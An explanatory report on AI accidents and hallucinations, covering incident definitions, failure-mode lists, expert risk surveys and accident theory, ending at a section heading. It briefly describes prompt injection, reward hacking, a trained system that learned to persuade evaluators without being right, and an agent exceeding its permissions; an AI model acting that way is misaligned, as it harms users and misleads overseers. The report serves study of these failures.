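# Accidents and fabricated output in deployed AI: failure modes, evidence and prevention

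## What counts as an AI accident and what counts as a hallucination

An AI accident is unintended harm that arises from the design, behaviour or use of an AI system. A hallucination, or fabrication, is fluent output that a generative model (a program that produces text, images or other content) presents as fact although it is false or unsupported by the source the user supplied. The two overlap only partly, because a self-driving car can kill someone without generating any text, and a chatbot's invented answer does little damage until somebody acts on it.

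On 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber self-driving car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) reviews the official findings. The software had failed to identify the woman, who was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator in the car, whose job was to step in, was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check on their operators but rarely did. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates such crashes, faulted the company's "inadequate safety culture".

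In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude answered that it was a closed-end investment fund listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, but no one came to harm. None of the chatbots replied that it did not know or asked where the letters had come up.

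### How a model learns and how it writes

Developers train machine-learning systems on examples instead of writing rules for tasks such as recognising a pedestrian or expanding an acronym. They start with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, they run examples through the network, and after each batch an algorithm measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The finished model usually does well on material that resembles the examples, but developers learn how it handles anything else largely by trying it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that developers often cannot explain a model's behaviour, predict its specific failures or show that a given failure will not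 occur.

To deploy a model, or put it to use, developers first combine it with other software. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system made of several models, a chat window, web access and content filters. Once the system is in use, its inputs come from the world and may differ from the training data, a difference researchers call distribution shift.

A language model is a neural network that learns one narrow task: given the start of a text, predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any opening, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, and the loop runs until it produces a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, in which each factor is the probability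 of one token given all the tokens before it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model completing the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". Training on ordinary prose teaches the model to continue with a date and spell the month correctly. If the training text never mentioned this man's birthday, the model will invent a date that looks exactly like a real one. The basic process of generating text doesn't check the sentence against the facts. Developers then train the model further, rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and often connect it to a search engine or a database. These steps have made hallucinations less common but have not eliminated them. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining hallucinations partly to tests that reward guessing.

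### Accidents, incidents and hazards

Researchers still cite the definition of an accident that Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The short version is "unintended and harmful behavior" that emerges from poor design. The broader version covers cases where a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only loosely specified, and the system built for it produced harmful results that nobody expected. In their running example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The robot works properly, but its designer rewarded cleaning without accounting for vases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) more generally uses "accidental" for harm that nobody intended, and notes that a system can cause such harm while carrying out its task effectively.

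Raji and Dobbe object that this definition relies too heavily on the designer's point of view. Uber was in effect testing an unfinished product on public roads, and everyone involved expected it to fail sometimes, so the failure was hardly "unexpected". It came mostly from how the company ran its safety measures. They also point to harms that fall on people whose interests the designer never considered. Netflix's designers wanted better film recommendations and the company ran a public contest to improve them, but subscribers sued over the exposure of their viewing records. Both objections are sound, and they are the reason to define an accident as unintended harm from design, behaviour or use, even if the harm was expected or its cause was not technical.

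People who collect cases usually count each one as an incident. As of July 2025 there was no consensus on what counts as an incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which includes both harms and near misses. Two definitions matter most in practice because large public collections use them.

One belongs to the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases whose two-tier scheme of incidents and issues comes from aviation and computer security. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out its current rules, which define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system need not be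 the main cause. The definition includes "alleged" because the archive records public claims and does not rule on them.

The other comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human and legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm.

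The schemes part ways over the near miss, an event that something stopped before it did harm:

| What happened | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Harm occurred | Incident | Incident |
| An event nearly caused harm | Incident ("near harm") | Hazard |
| A danger exists, but no event yet | Issue | Hazard |

Suppose a factory robot swings about dangerously until a worker cuts the power. Atherton and McGregor would classify this as a near harm, and therefore an incident. Under the OECD wording it is a hazard, because an incident in the strict sense is a harm that has occurred. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, the database's editors will usually record no near harm, since a built-in safeguard worked. Totals from the two collections are therefore not comparable without adjusting for near misses.

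Real cases are harder to classify than the table suggests. In one early coding exercise, the AI Incident Database marked 44 cases as unclear between harm and near miss, more than the 41 in which harm was certain. The OECD's own monitor uses language models to classify events from news stories. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three news articles appear to describe a hazard, so the label can depend on how journalists wrote the story.

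### Where accident shades into misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. A scammer who clones a voice to extract money is misusing a tool that works as designed. A lawyer who files a brief without noticing that the software made up a precedent is at the other extreme, because the lawyer used the tool deliberately but meant no harm. Many cases fall between these two, and how to classify them is disputed.

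Investigations of the Tempe crash found that the car had detected the woman it hit early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, though early commentary had blamed its vision software (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019, *Thinking About Risks From AI*). Engineers had deliberately turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that talking about accidents and misuse focuses attention on the immediate cause of harm and misses the incentives that led to it, which they call structural causes.

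Some writers would not call a case like this an accident. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter takes the post's position to be that negligent harm is not accidental. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents while still blaming Boeing for them. Shah's usage is more practical, so negligent harm counts as accidental. Intent is a separate question from blame, and classifying cases by blame would mean waiting for the courts to rule.

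Attacks are also hard to classify. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database, and an AI agent (a system that takes actions through tools, with little step-by-step direction) reads and follows them. The system has failed and the user intended no harm, but the attacker did. Since the harm was deliberate, this is misuse, though the same weakness might also have caused an accident. Atherton and McGregor treat misuse, failure and security as overlapping views of a case, and Perset and Aranda include intentional misuse in the "use" of a system. Totals from either collection therefore mix accidents with misuse unless an analyst separates them.

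### What makes an accident large

A large-scale accident is one whose harm is very severe or reaches very many people. Official definitions are strongest on severity. Perset and Aranda call an incident serious if, for example, it kills someone or irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. They reserve "disaster" for an incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. They also note that several small incidents can add up to a serious one.

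How fast an AI system acts determines whether anyone can step in before it does harm. Amodei and colleagues contrasted programs that only make recommendations to a person with machines that control an industrial process directly, where people may be unable to correct a harm in time. AI agents raise the same concern in office software, where an agent can send a private image to the wrong service before its user can object.

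Identical copies of software also share the same faults, so many can fail at once, whereas human drivers do not all make the same mistake at the same moment. Raji and Dobbe describe how Tesla trains new driving models on data from its customers' cars and then updates all the vehicles together. A faulty update would reach the whole fleet. The AI Incident Database introduced a "variant" category because a single machine-learning system can produce many similar incidents. Different products can also fail together if they share a base model or a tool. Researchers call this correlated failure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence for it among deployed agents as still limited.

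### Two kinds of hallucination, and lying

The PGGB answers were false about the world, and anyone who knows what PGGB means can mark them wrong. Another kind of hallucination occurs when a user supplies a document and asks for a summary or an answer based on it, and the document doesn't support the output. If a doctor's letter names a drug but gives no dose, a summary that adds the usual dose is unfaithful to the letter, even if the dose is medically correct. A summary that repeats an error in the letter is false about the world, but it is not a hallucination with respect to its source. A system can do well on one test and badly on the other, so a reported hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test the researchers used.

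A hallucination differs from a lie, in which someone says what they don't believe in order to mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines AI deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. A hallucination requires no goal; token-by-token prediction with a gap in the training data is enough to produce one. Some cases fall between the two. In one experiment cited in the report, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it right more often. Training had rewarded persuasion, and a reader could not have told from the text of a wrong answer whether it came from that reward or from a lack of knowledge.

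Instead of fabricating an answer, a model can abstain by declining to answer, saying that it does not know or asking for more context. When a model abstains on some questions, its hallucination rate depends on which questions are counted. If a model faces 100 questions, answers 50 correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 30, its hallucination rate is 20% of all questions, 29% of the questions it attempted, or 40% of those it did not get right. All three measures are legitimate, but two models' rates can be compared only if they use the same denominator.

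A hallucination becomes part of an accident when it leads to harm. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a wrong chatbot answer that nobody relies on is usually not an incident, but a made-up legal authority that reaches a court is one.

### Preventive measures and the evidence about them

Proposals for preventing both problems centre on four measures. Testing means measuring a system's behaviour under chosen conditions, usually before release. Monitoring means watching the system in use to detect and stop failures. An audit is a structured examination of a system or its developer against stated criteria, by an internal or outside party. Human oversight means arrangements that let a person check, correct or stop a system. Having a measure in place is poor evidence that it works. Uber had two of these when its automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, an operator at the wheel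 and a way for managers to review the operator's conduct.

Surveys and lists by experts show what they think could go wrong with AI and which failures they fear most. Theory explains why a failure should occur and under what assumptions. Experiments can show whether a change, such as letting a model look things up, makes fabrication rarer under controlled conditions, but not whether the improvement holds in ordinary use.

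Field counts include only the incidents people report. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI and how often that use causes harm. They roughly estimate that chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million conversations with Americans in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to about a third. The estimate extends OpenAI's figures for its own products to every chatbot, and the absolute numbers could be far off.

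Case reports can show how causes combined in a single accident, as the Tempe investigation did with a disabled brake and a distracted operator, but not how common that combination is. The most direct evidence of whether testing, monitoring, auditing or oversight catches failures in practice is the operating record of what each measure caught, what it missed, and how people responded to its warnings.

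## Expert judgement: the failure modes researchers list and the ones they fear most

A failure mode is a distinct way a system can go wrong. Engineers list failure modes so they can design and test against each one. Four lists published between 2016 and 2026 cover most of the failures researchers have named for AI. The lists are based on very different material (an imaginary robot, invented scenarios, news reports and published studies), so they miss different failures.

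### How researchers made the lists

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley listed five problems, grouped by where in the making of a system something could go wrong. Two come from a badly chosen objective, the score that training pushes a system to maximise. The system may damage things that the score ignores (negative side effects), or it may find a trick that earns a high score without doing the job (reward hacking). In the third, the designer can recognise good work but checking it often is impractical (scalable oversight). The last two concern learning. A system may try something dangerous to find out what happens (unsafe exploration), or it may meet conditions unlike those in its training (distributional shift). They chose problems on which researchers could already run experiments, which may explain why the list omits untrained users and careless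 installation.

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a report for US policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a three-part scheme from a safety team at the AI company DeepMind. In a robustness failure, abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Assurance is the main addition to the 2016 list, since it covers operators who fail to notice a fault or have no way to intervene. The report illustrates the scheme with twelve invented scenarios, most of them modelled on real incidents, which show that such accidents are conceivable but not that they are likely.

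Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, worked from reported cases instead. They began with more than 800 entries in the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incident and Controversy Repository, a public spreadsheet that journalism professionals help to fill. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which someone had presented the technology as AI, machine learning or data-driven and a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They then tagged each case by cause, and merged and regrouped the tags until four groups remained:

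- impossible tasks, which no system could perform;
- engineering failures, in the design, the implementation or the safety features;
- failures after deployment, when outside conditions, attackers or unplanned uses upset a system;
- communication failures, when someone exaggerates or misdescribes what a product can do.

Raji and colleagues complain that people debating AI policy assume the products work and argue only about how they should be used. Theirs is the only one of the four lists that includes products that could never have worked. However, they don't say how many failures fall under each type, and they leave out failures that began in the surrounding infrastructure.

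The reliability chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises published research on general-purpose AI, or systems that can do many kinds of task. Outside specialists, companies, civil-society groups and a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries reviewed the drafts. The chapter lists five kinds of failure: hallucination, errors in basic reasoning, failure on unfamiliar inputs, misuse of tools by agents, and poor coordination or conflict between agents. Agents can act before a user can object, and they can also pass errors to one another. If a lead agent divides a literature search among several others, one agent's mistake can end up in the combined review.

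*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that a language model often complies with harmful requests more readily as an agent than as a chatbot. A good safety result for a chatbot therefore may not hold for an agent that uses the same model.

### The combined catalogue

The lists share many failure modes but give them different names. For instance, Amodei and colleagues' "distributional shift" appears under robustness in the 2021 and 2022 lists and as "out-of-distribution failure" in the 2026 list. Merging the lists and leaving out deliberate attacks gives fourteen failure modes.

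| Failure mode | How it arises | Example | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | No available data reveal what the system should predict | Predicting criminality from a face | Proof of performance before sale |
| Wrong objective | The score omits something people care about | Factory software wrecks machines to avoid outages further down the line (invented) | Penalty for side effects |
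| Scarce feedback | Checking the work costs too much to do often | A robot throws out a phone with the rubbish (invented) | AI systems that help supervise others |
| Unsafe exploration | Learning by trial includes dangerous trials | A robot puts a wet mop in a socket (invented) | Trials in an isolated environment |
| Bad data | Training records are wrong or incomplete | Idaho's formula for disability support | Data validation |
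| Distribution shift | Conditions in use differ from those in training | A skin-cancer app misses cancers on dark skin (invented) | Outside testing in the new setting |
| Brittle perception | A small or odd feature changes how the system reads an input | A driverless taxi brakes for a face on a bus advertisement (invented) | Training on difficult inputs |
| Fabricated output | A model fills a gap with plausible text | A legal brief cites a precedent that doesn't exist | Retrieval from a database; tests of calibration |
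| Faulty integration | One program passes on data that another misreads | Test data in a live feed shut down power plants (invented) | Checks that reject implausible inputs |
| Missing safeguard | Designers add no protection against a foreseeable fault | A gesture can silence a smoke alarm by accident | Failsafes |
| Over-broad permissions | An agent can do more than its task requires | An agent tidying one folder deletes a shared archive (invented) | Limits on access; sandboxing |
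| Conflict between agents | Each agent's goal works against the group's | Agents mismanage a resource they share | Monitoring of agents' interactions |
| Misplaced trust | People stop checking, or sellers oversell | Dispatchers leave a strange ambulance routing alone (invented) | User training; working appeals |
| Undetected drift | The world changes and nobody rechecks the model | A chatbot gives outdated information as current | Monitoring in use |

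**Task and objective.** A system will fail if its task is impossible, however well engineers build it. Raji and colleagues classify predictive policing as an impossible task because it would need accurate records of when and where crimes occur. Real records also reflect which victims report crimes and where the police patrol.

A wrong objective is harder to repair than it looks. A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but no one can list everything else the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty on change, measured as the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the world's present state sᵢ and its initial state s₀. A robot with this penalty would also resist changes that people make. The designer could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is not always safe, for example when the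 robot is carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designer measures distance. For example, a spinning fan could count as constant or as constantly changing.

**Learning and data.** When feedback is scarce, a system has to generalise from a few human judgements. A cleaning robot should treat a stray sweet wrapper and a stray phone differently, but it can't ask the owner about every object. Systems that learn by trial and error risk unsafe exploration, since they have to try unfamiliar actions and some of the results are irreversible.

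Errors in the data carry over into the model. Idaho's developers threw out two-thirds of their records because of entry errors and figures that made no sense, then built the formula from the rest.

Distribution shift can do harm even when the data are accurate. In Arnold and Toner's skin-cancer scenario, the developer's field tests look excellent because the test subjects, like the training subjects, come mainly from northern Europe. Brittle perception is a failure on a single input, as when the taxi's software correctly finds a face but the face is printed on a bus. Raji and colleagues cite research on image-recognition models that failed when the lighting or an object's pose changed, even though developers had tested them against artificial distortions.

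A language model fabricates when it lacks a fact, and retrieval supplies documents that may contain that fact. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy, and whether it can recognize when to abstain or pass a question to a person. An average accuracy score can hide both kinds of failure.

In faulty integration, each program may work as its makers intended but rely on a wrong assumption about another. Arnold and Toner imagine an engineer who accidentally puts simulated figures into a public data feed during a routine exercise. A power company's software reads them as a real oversupply and shuts down several large plants within seconds.

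A foreseeable fault becomes dangerous when there is no safeguard against it. Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector in 2014 because users could switch it off with a wave of the hand and might do so unintentionally. No sensor can recognise a wave perfectly, so the device needed a failsafe.

Overly broad permissions increase the damage that an ordinary mistake can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes access, such as an internet connection, from permission to take particular actions, such as running code or starting a payment. The report is discussing loss of control over future systems, but the distinction applies equally to a present-day agent that misreads an instruction. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment, and infrastructure for identifying agents. Conflict between agents needs a different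 remedy. Each agent may do its own task correctly while the group does badly, so developers have to watch how the agents interact.

The better a system performs, the more likely people are to trust it when they shouldn't. The dispatchers in the ambulance scenario notice that the software is sending patients to only a few hospitals, but they do nothing because its earlier odd decisions had turned out well. In Idaho, officials reviewing appeals similarly felt that questioning "the quality of this result" was beyond their authority and expertise. Sellers can also encourage unwarranted trust. Amazon said that police should use a 95% or 99% confidence threshold for its face-recognition service, but its own promotion had used 80% or 85%.

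Drift occurs because a model keeps the patterns it learned while laws, prices and habits change. It can go undetected because the model's answers look as confident as before, so somebody has to keep comparing them with current facts. None of the four lists gives drift its own heading, though Raji and colleagues include changing external conditions under robustness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that reliance on outdated information may escape testing before release and show up only in real use.

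### Which failures worry experts most

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. It began with 272 experts in 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. The researchers or other participants invited 826 people directly, and 163 (20%) of them took part. The other participants came through an open sign-up form and professional networks, for which the researchers could not track a response rate.

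Each participant chose the three of 24 risk areas that they were "most concerned about causing harm over the next 5 years". Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, then centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Most of these are not accidents, and overreliance and unsafe use, the area closest to misplaced trust, came eighth. Little more than a quarter of the experts chose even the top area, so the survey shows no agreement on a single greatest danger.

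Accidents are more prominent in the severity ratings. Participants rated only the areas they knew, so each area had between 34 and 163 raters. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The figures below assume that companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks.

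| Area of risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

False or misleading information is the area closest to hallucination, because its definition covers AI systems that "inadvertently generate or spread" it. Deliberate disinformation was listed separately. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that makes the release of unsafe and error-prone systems more likely, and "dangerous capabilities" covers both misuse and accidents. Overreliance ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but only twentieth by severity, possibly because it does modest harm to many people, which scores low on a scale that runs up to a million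 deaths.

The probabilities deserve less weight than the rankings. Saeri and colleagues caution that their participants were risk specialists with no record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Earlier research also found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Even if companies and governments took practical precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 5% in all 24 areas. They expected precautions to help, lowering the figure for competitive dynamics to 7%, but the researchers did not ask which precautions would work.

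In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. That result alone doesn't show which failures prompted their view.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which was the usual reference for several years. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very high probabilities. The question did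 not separate accidents from misuse, and the answers predate most of today's AI agents.

The results also depend on who is asked. When the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the question beforehand, the mean was 50.5%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about safety may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn about it.

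### Expert lists compared with recorded harm

Neither lists nor surveys measure how often failures happen. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) tested how closely the lists match recorded harm. They also examined what developers write about risk in model cards, the documents that companies and individuals publish to describe their models.

In July 2024, researchers collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, usually because the developer had left the template's default text in place. Removing duplicates left 2,863 distinct risks, which the researchers compared with 967 risks from researchers' frameworks and 869 cases in the AI Incident Database.

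Developers wrote mostly about technical matters such as model limitations, safety and bias, which accounted for over half of the recorded harms. Researchers focused more on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together accounted for fewer than 15% of incidents. Both groups gave too little attention to malicious use and misinformation, the largest share of the incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that these harms are hard to foresee because they depend on how people behave.

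The comparison is approximate because a language model sorted the risks into categories, and it agreed with human coders on 84% of a sample of 50. The incident records also tend to miss failures that nobody notices, such as slow drift in a model's accuracy, because these seldom reach the news.

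## Theory: how a small fault becomes a large accident

The lists of failure modes treat faults one at a time, but the harm a fault does depends on the system around it. Most theory on this subject predates modern machine learning and comes from the study of aircraft and nuclear and chemical plants. Researchers have since applied it to AI.

### Normal accidents

In 1979 more than half the core of a reactor melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow attributes the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one alone. Together the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

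In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow explained such events by two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last quickly and in a fixed order, so nobody has time to stop the process or find a substitute. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can take an absent teacher's class. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that in such a system, small failures will sooner or later combine and spread before anyone understands them. He called the result a "normal" accident because it is an inescapable feature of the system, even if it is rare.

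Adding safeguards does not necessarily help, because each one is another part that can fail or affect the others. Ten parts form 45 possible pairs, and two extra safeguards raise that to 66. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a partial meltdown at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, which happened after a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. The same problem occurs in software. NASA flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system to protect against software errors. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) reports that every software problem in the flight tests came from the code that managed the two versions.

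*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an argument by the researcher Matthijs Maas that AI is prone to normal accidents because AI systems are complex and opaque, they interact quickly, and their developers weigh safety against other goals while racing competitors. The remedies that follow are to limit how deeply AI is built into important services, how fast it acts and how much it does without a person. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model's output can pass through automated steps into decisions that are hard to reverse. Much of this depends on how the model is deployed. The same model is loosely coupled to the world if it drafts a letter for someone to read the next day, but tightly coupled if it can send payments.

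### The reply from high-reliability organisations

Another group of researchers, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, including US air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. They found that leaders treated safety as a goal alongside performance, and that staff trained constantly, learned from near misses and duplicated important equipment and checks. On the carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing.

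That last practice addresses a dilemma Perrow posed. He thought tight coupling requires central control, because responses must be fast, while complexity requires local control, because only the people at the scene can make sense of a strange failure. He doubted that an organisation could have both. The high-reliability researchers replied that it can if it sets goals and training centrally and makes decisions locally.

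In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) applies research on high-reliability organisations to AI. He argues that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI system together must function as such an organisation. If so, two hospitals with the same diagnostic model should have quite different accident records, depending on how well they train staff and follow up near misses. Perrow's theory implies that good management makes accidents less frequent but cannot eliminate them while the system stays complex and tightly coupled.

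Dulac and colleagues dispute the evidence for high reliability. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart so that there is time to correct a mistake, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone its flights. Both systems are therefore loosely coupled, and their good records fit Perrow's theory. The high-reliability researchers also wrote that people in these organisations know "almost everything technical about what they are doing". Developers of AI models do not have that knowledge, so the carriers' record is weak evidence that good organisation would be enough to prevent AI accidents.

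Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy (duplicate parts). Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, loosen the coupling or fit an interlock, a device that blocks an unsafe action. Several of these remedies make a system less complex.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an attempt to reconcile the two schools by examining how organisations change over time. Staff find shortcuts that work, a good safety record makes them complacent, and daily practice gradually departs from written procedure. The organisation remains reliable until an unusual event requires close coordination, which it is no longer prepared for. A team that stops reading an AI agent's logs after six months without an incident would be drifting in this way.

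### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a different account called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). She starts with safety constraints, which are limits the system must never exceed, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. An accident happens when a constraint isn't enforced, even if no part has broken. The Mars Polar Lander crashed this way, although its legs and software worked as designed. When the legs unfolded, they produced a stray signal, which the software interpreted as a landing, so it shut off the engines.

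Leveson also objects to tracing an accident back through a chain of events to a root cause, because investigators choose where the chain starts. In 1995 an airliner turned towards mountains near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" instead of "ROZO" into the navigation computer. Leveson lists seven explanations that fit these events, ranging from pilot error to a missing international standard for navigation databases.

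STAMP replaces the chain with a control loop. In Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), a controller, who may be a person or a program, has a picture of the process, acts on it and corrects the picture through feedback. Suppose, for example, that a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and the constraint is that it must never pay an invoice twice. The developer trains and updates the model. An operator at the company sets the agent's permissions and can pause it. The agent makes payments, and a log of them goes back to the operator. The operator reports errors to the developer, who changes the model. The loop can break in at least six places:

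| Part of the loop | How it can break |
|---|---|
| The constraint | Nobody specified that a double payment is an error |
| Developer's control of the model | An update changes how the agent reads invoice numbers, and the developer doesn't tell the company |
| Operator's picture of the agent | The operator wrongly believes that the agent checks for duplicates |
| Operator's control of the agent | The pause button stops new payments but not those already in the queue |
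| Feedback to the operator | The log marks both payments as successful, or arrives a day late |
| Feedback to the developer | Staff recover the money by hand and never report the fault |

People have died because feedback was lost. When private companies in Ontario took over water testing from a government laboratory, they had no duty to tell the responsible ministries if they found bacteria. Contaminated water in the town of Walkerton later made 2,400 people ill and killed seven.

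A more accurate model would not fix most of the breaks in the table. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a model's accuracy, similarly criticizes many approaches to AI safety for confusing safety with better functioning. Engineers in Leveson's tradition instead look for hazards, which they define as system states that can precede a loss, and try to make those states impossible or recoverable.

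### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of tight coupling

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after its software sent faulty orders to the market for about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The software did not use machine learning. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described the causes in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

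Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the code that counted how many shares the router had already traded, so the old function could no longer detect when an order was complete. They did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace it and reused the old function's on/off flag to start the new code. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

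When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and started the old function. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and the old function started running on those too.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails reporting an error in the router, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. A monitoring screen showed the firm's growing positions, but it did not show the limits, lagged when trading was heavy and could not block an order. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit that no software enforced. In STAMP's terms, the feedback existed but did not lead to any action that could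 stop the router in time.

The case is a clear example of tight coupling, since nothing between the router and the market paused the orders. It is a weaker example of an inevitable accident, because the SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented it. In Perrow's purest case, nobody does anything seriously wrong. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when a trading desk used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could also send mistaken orders, a question that a high-reliability organisation is supposed to ask. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty.

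### Many copies of one fault

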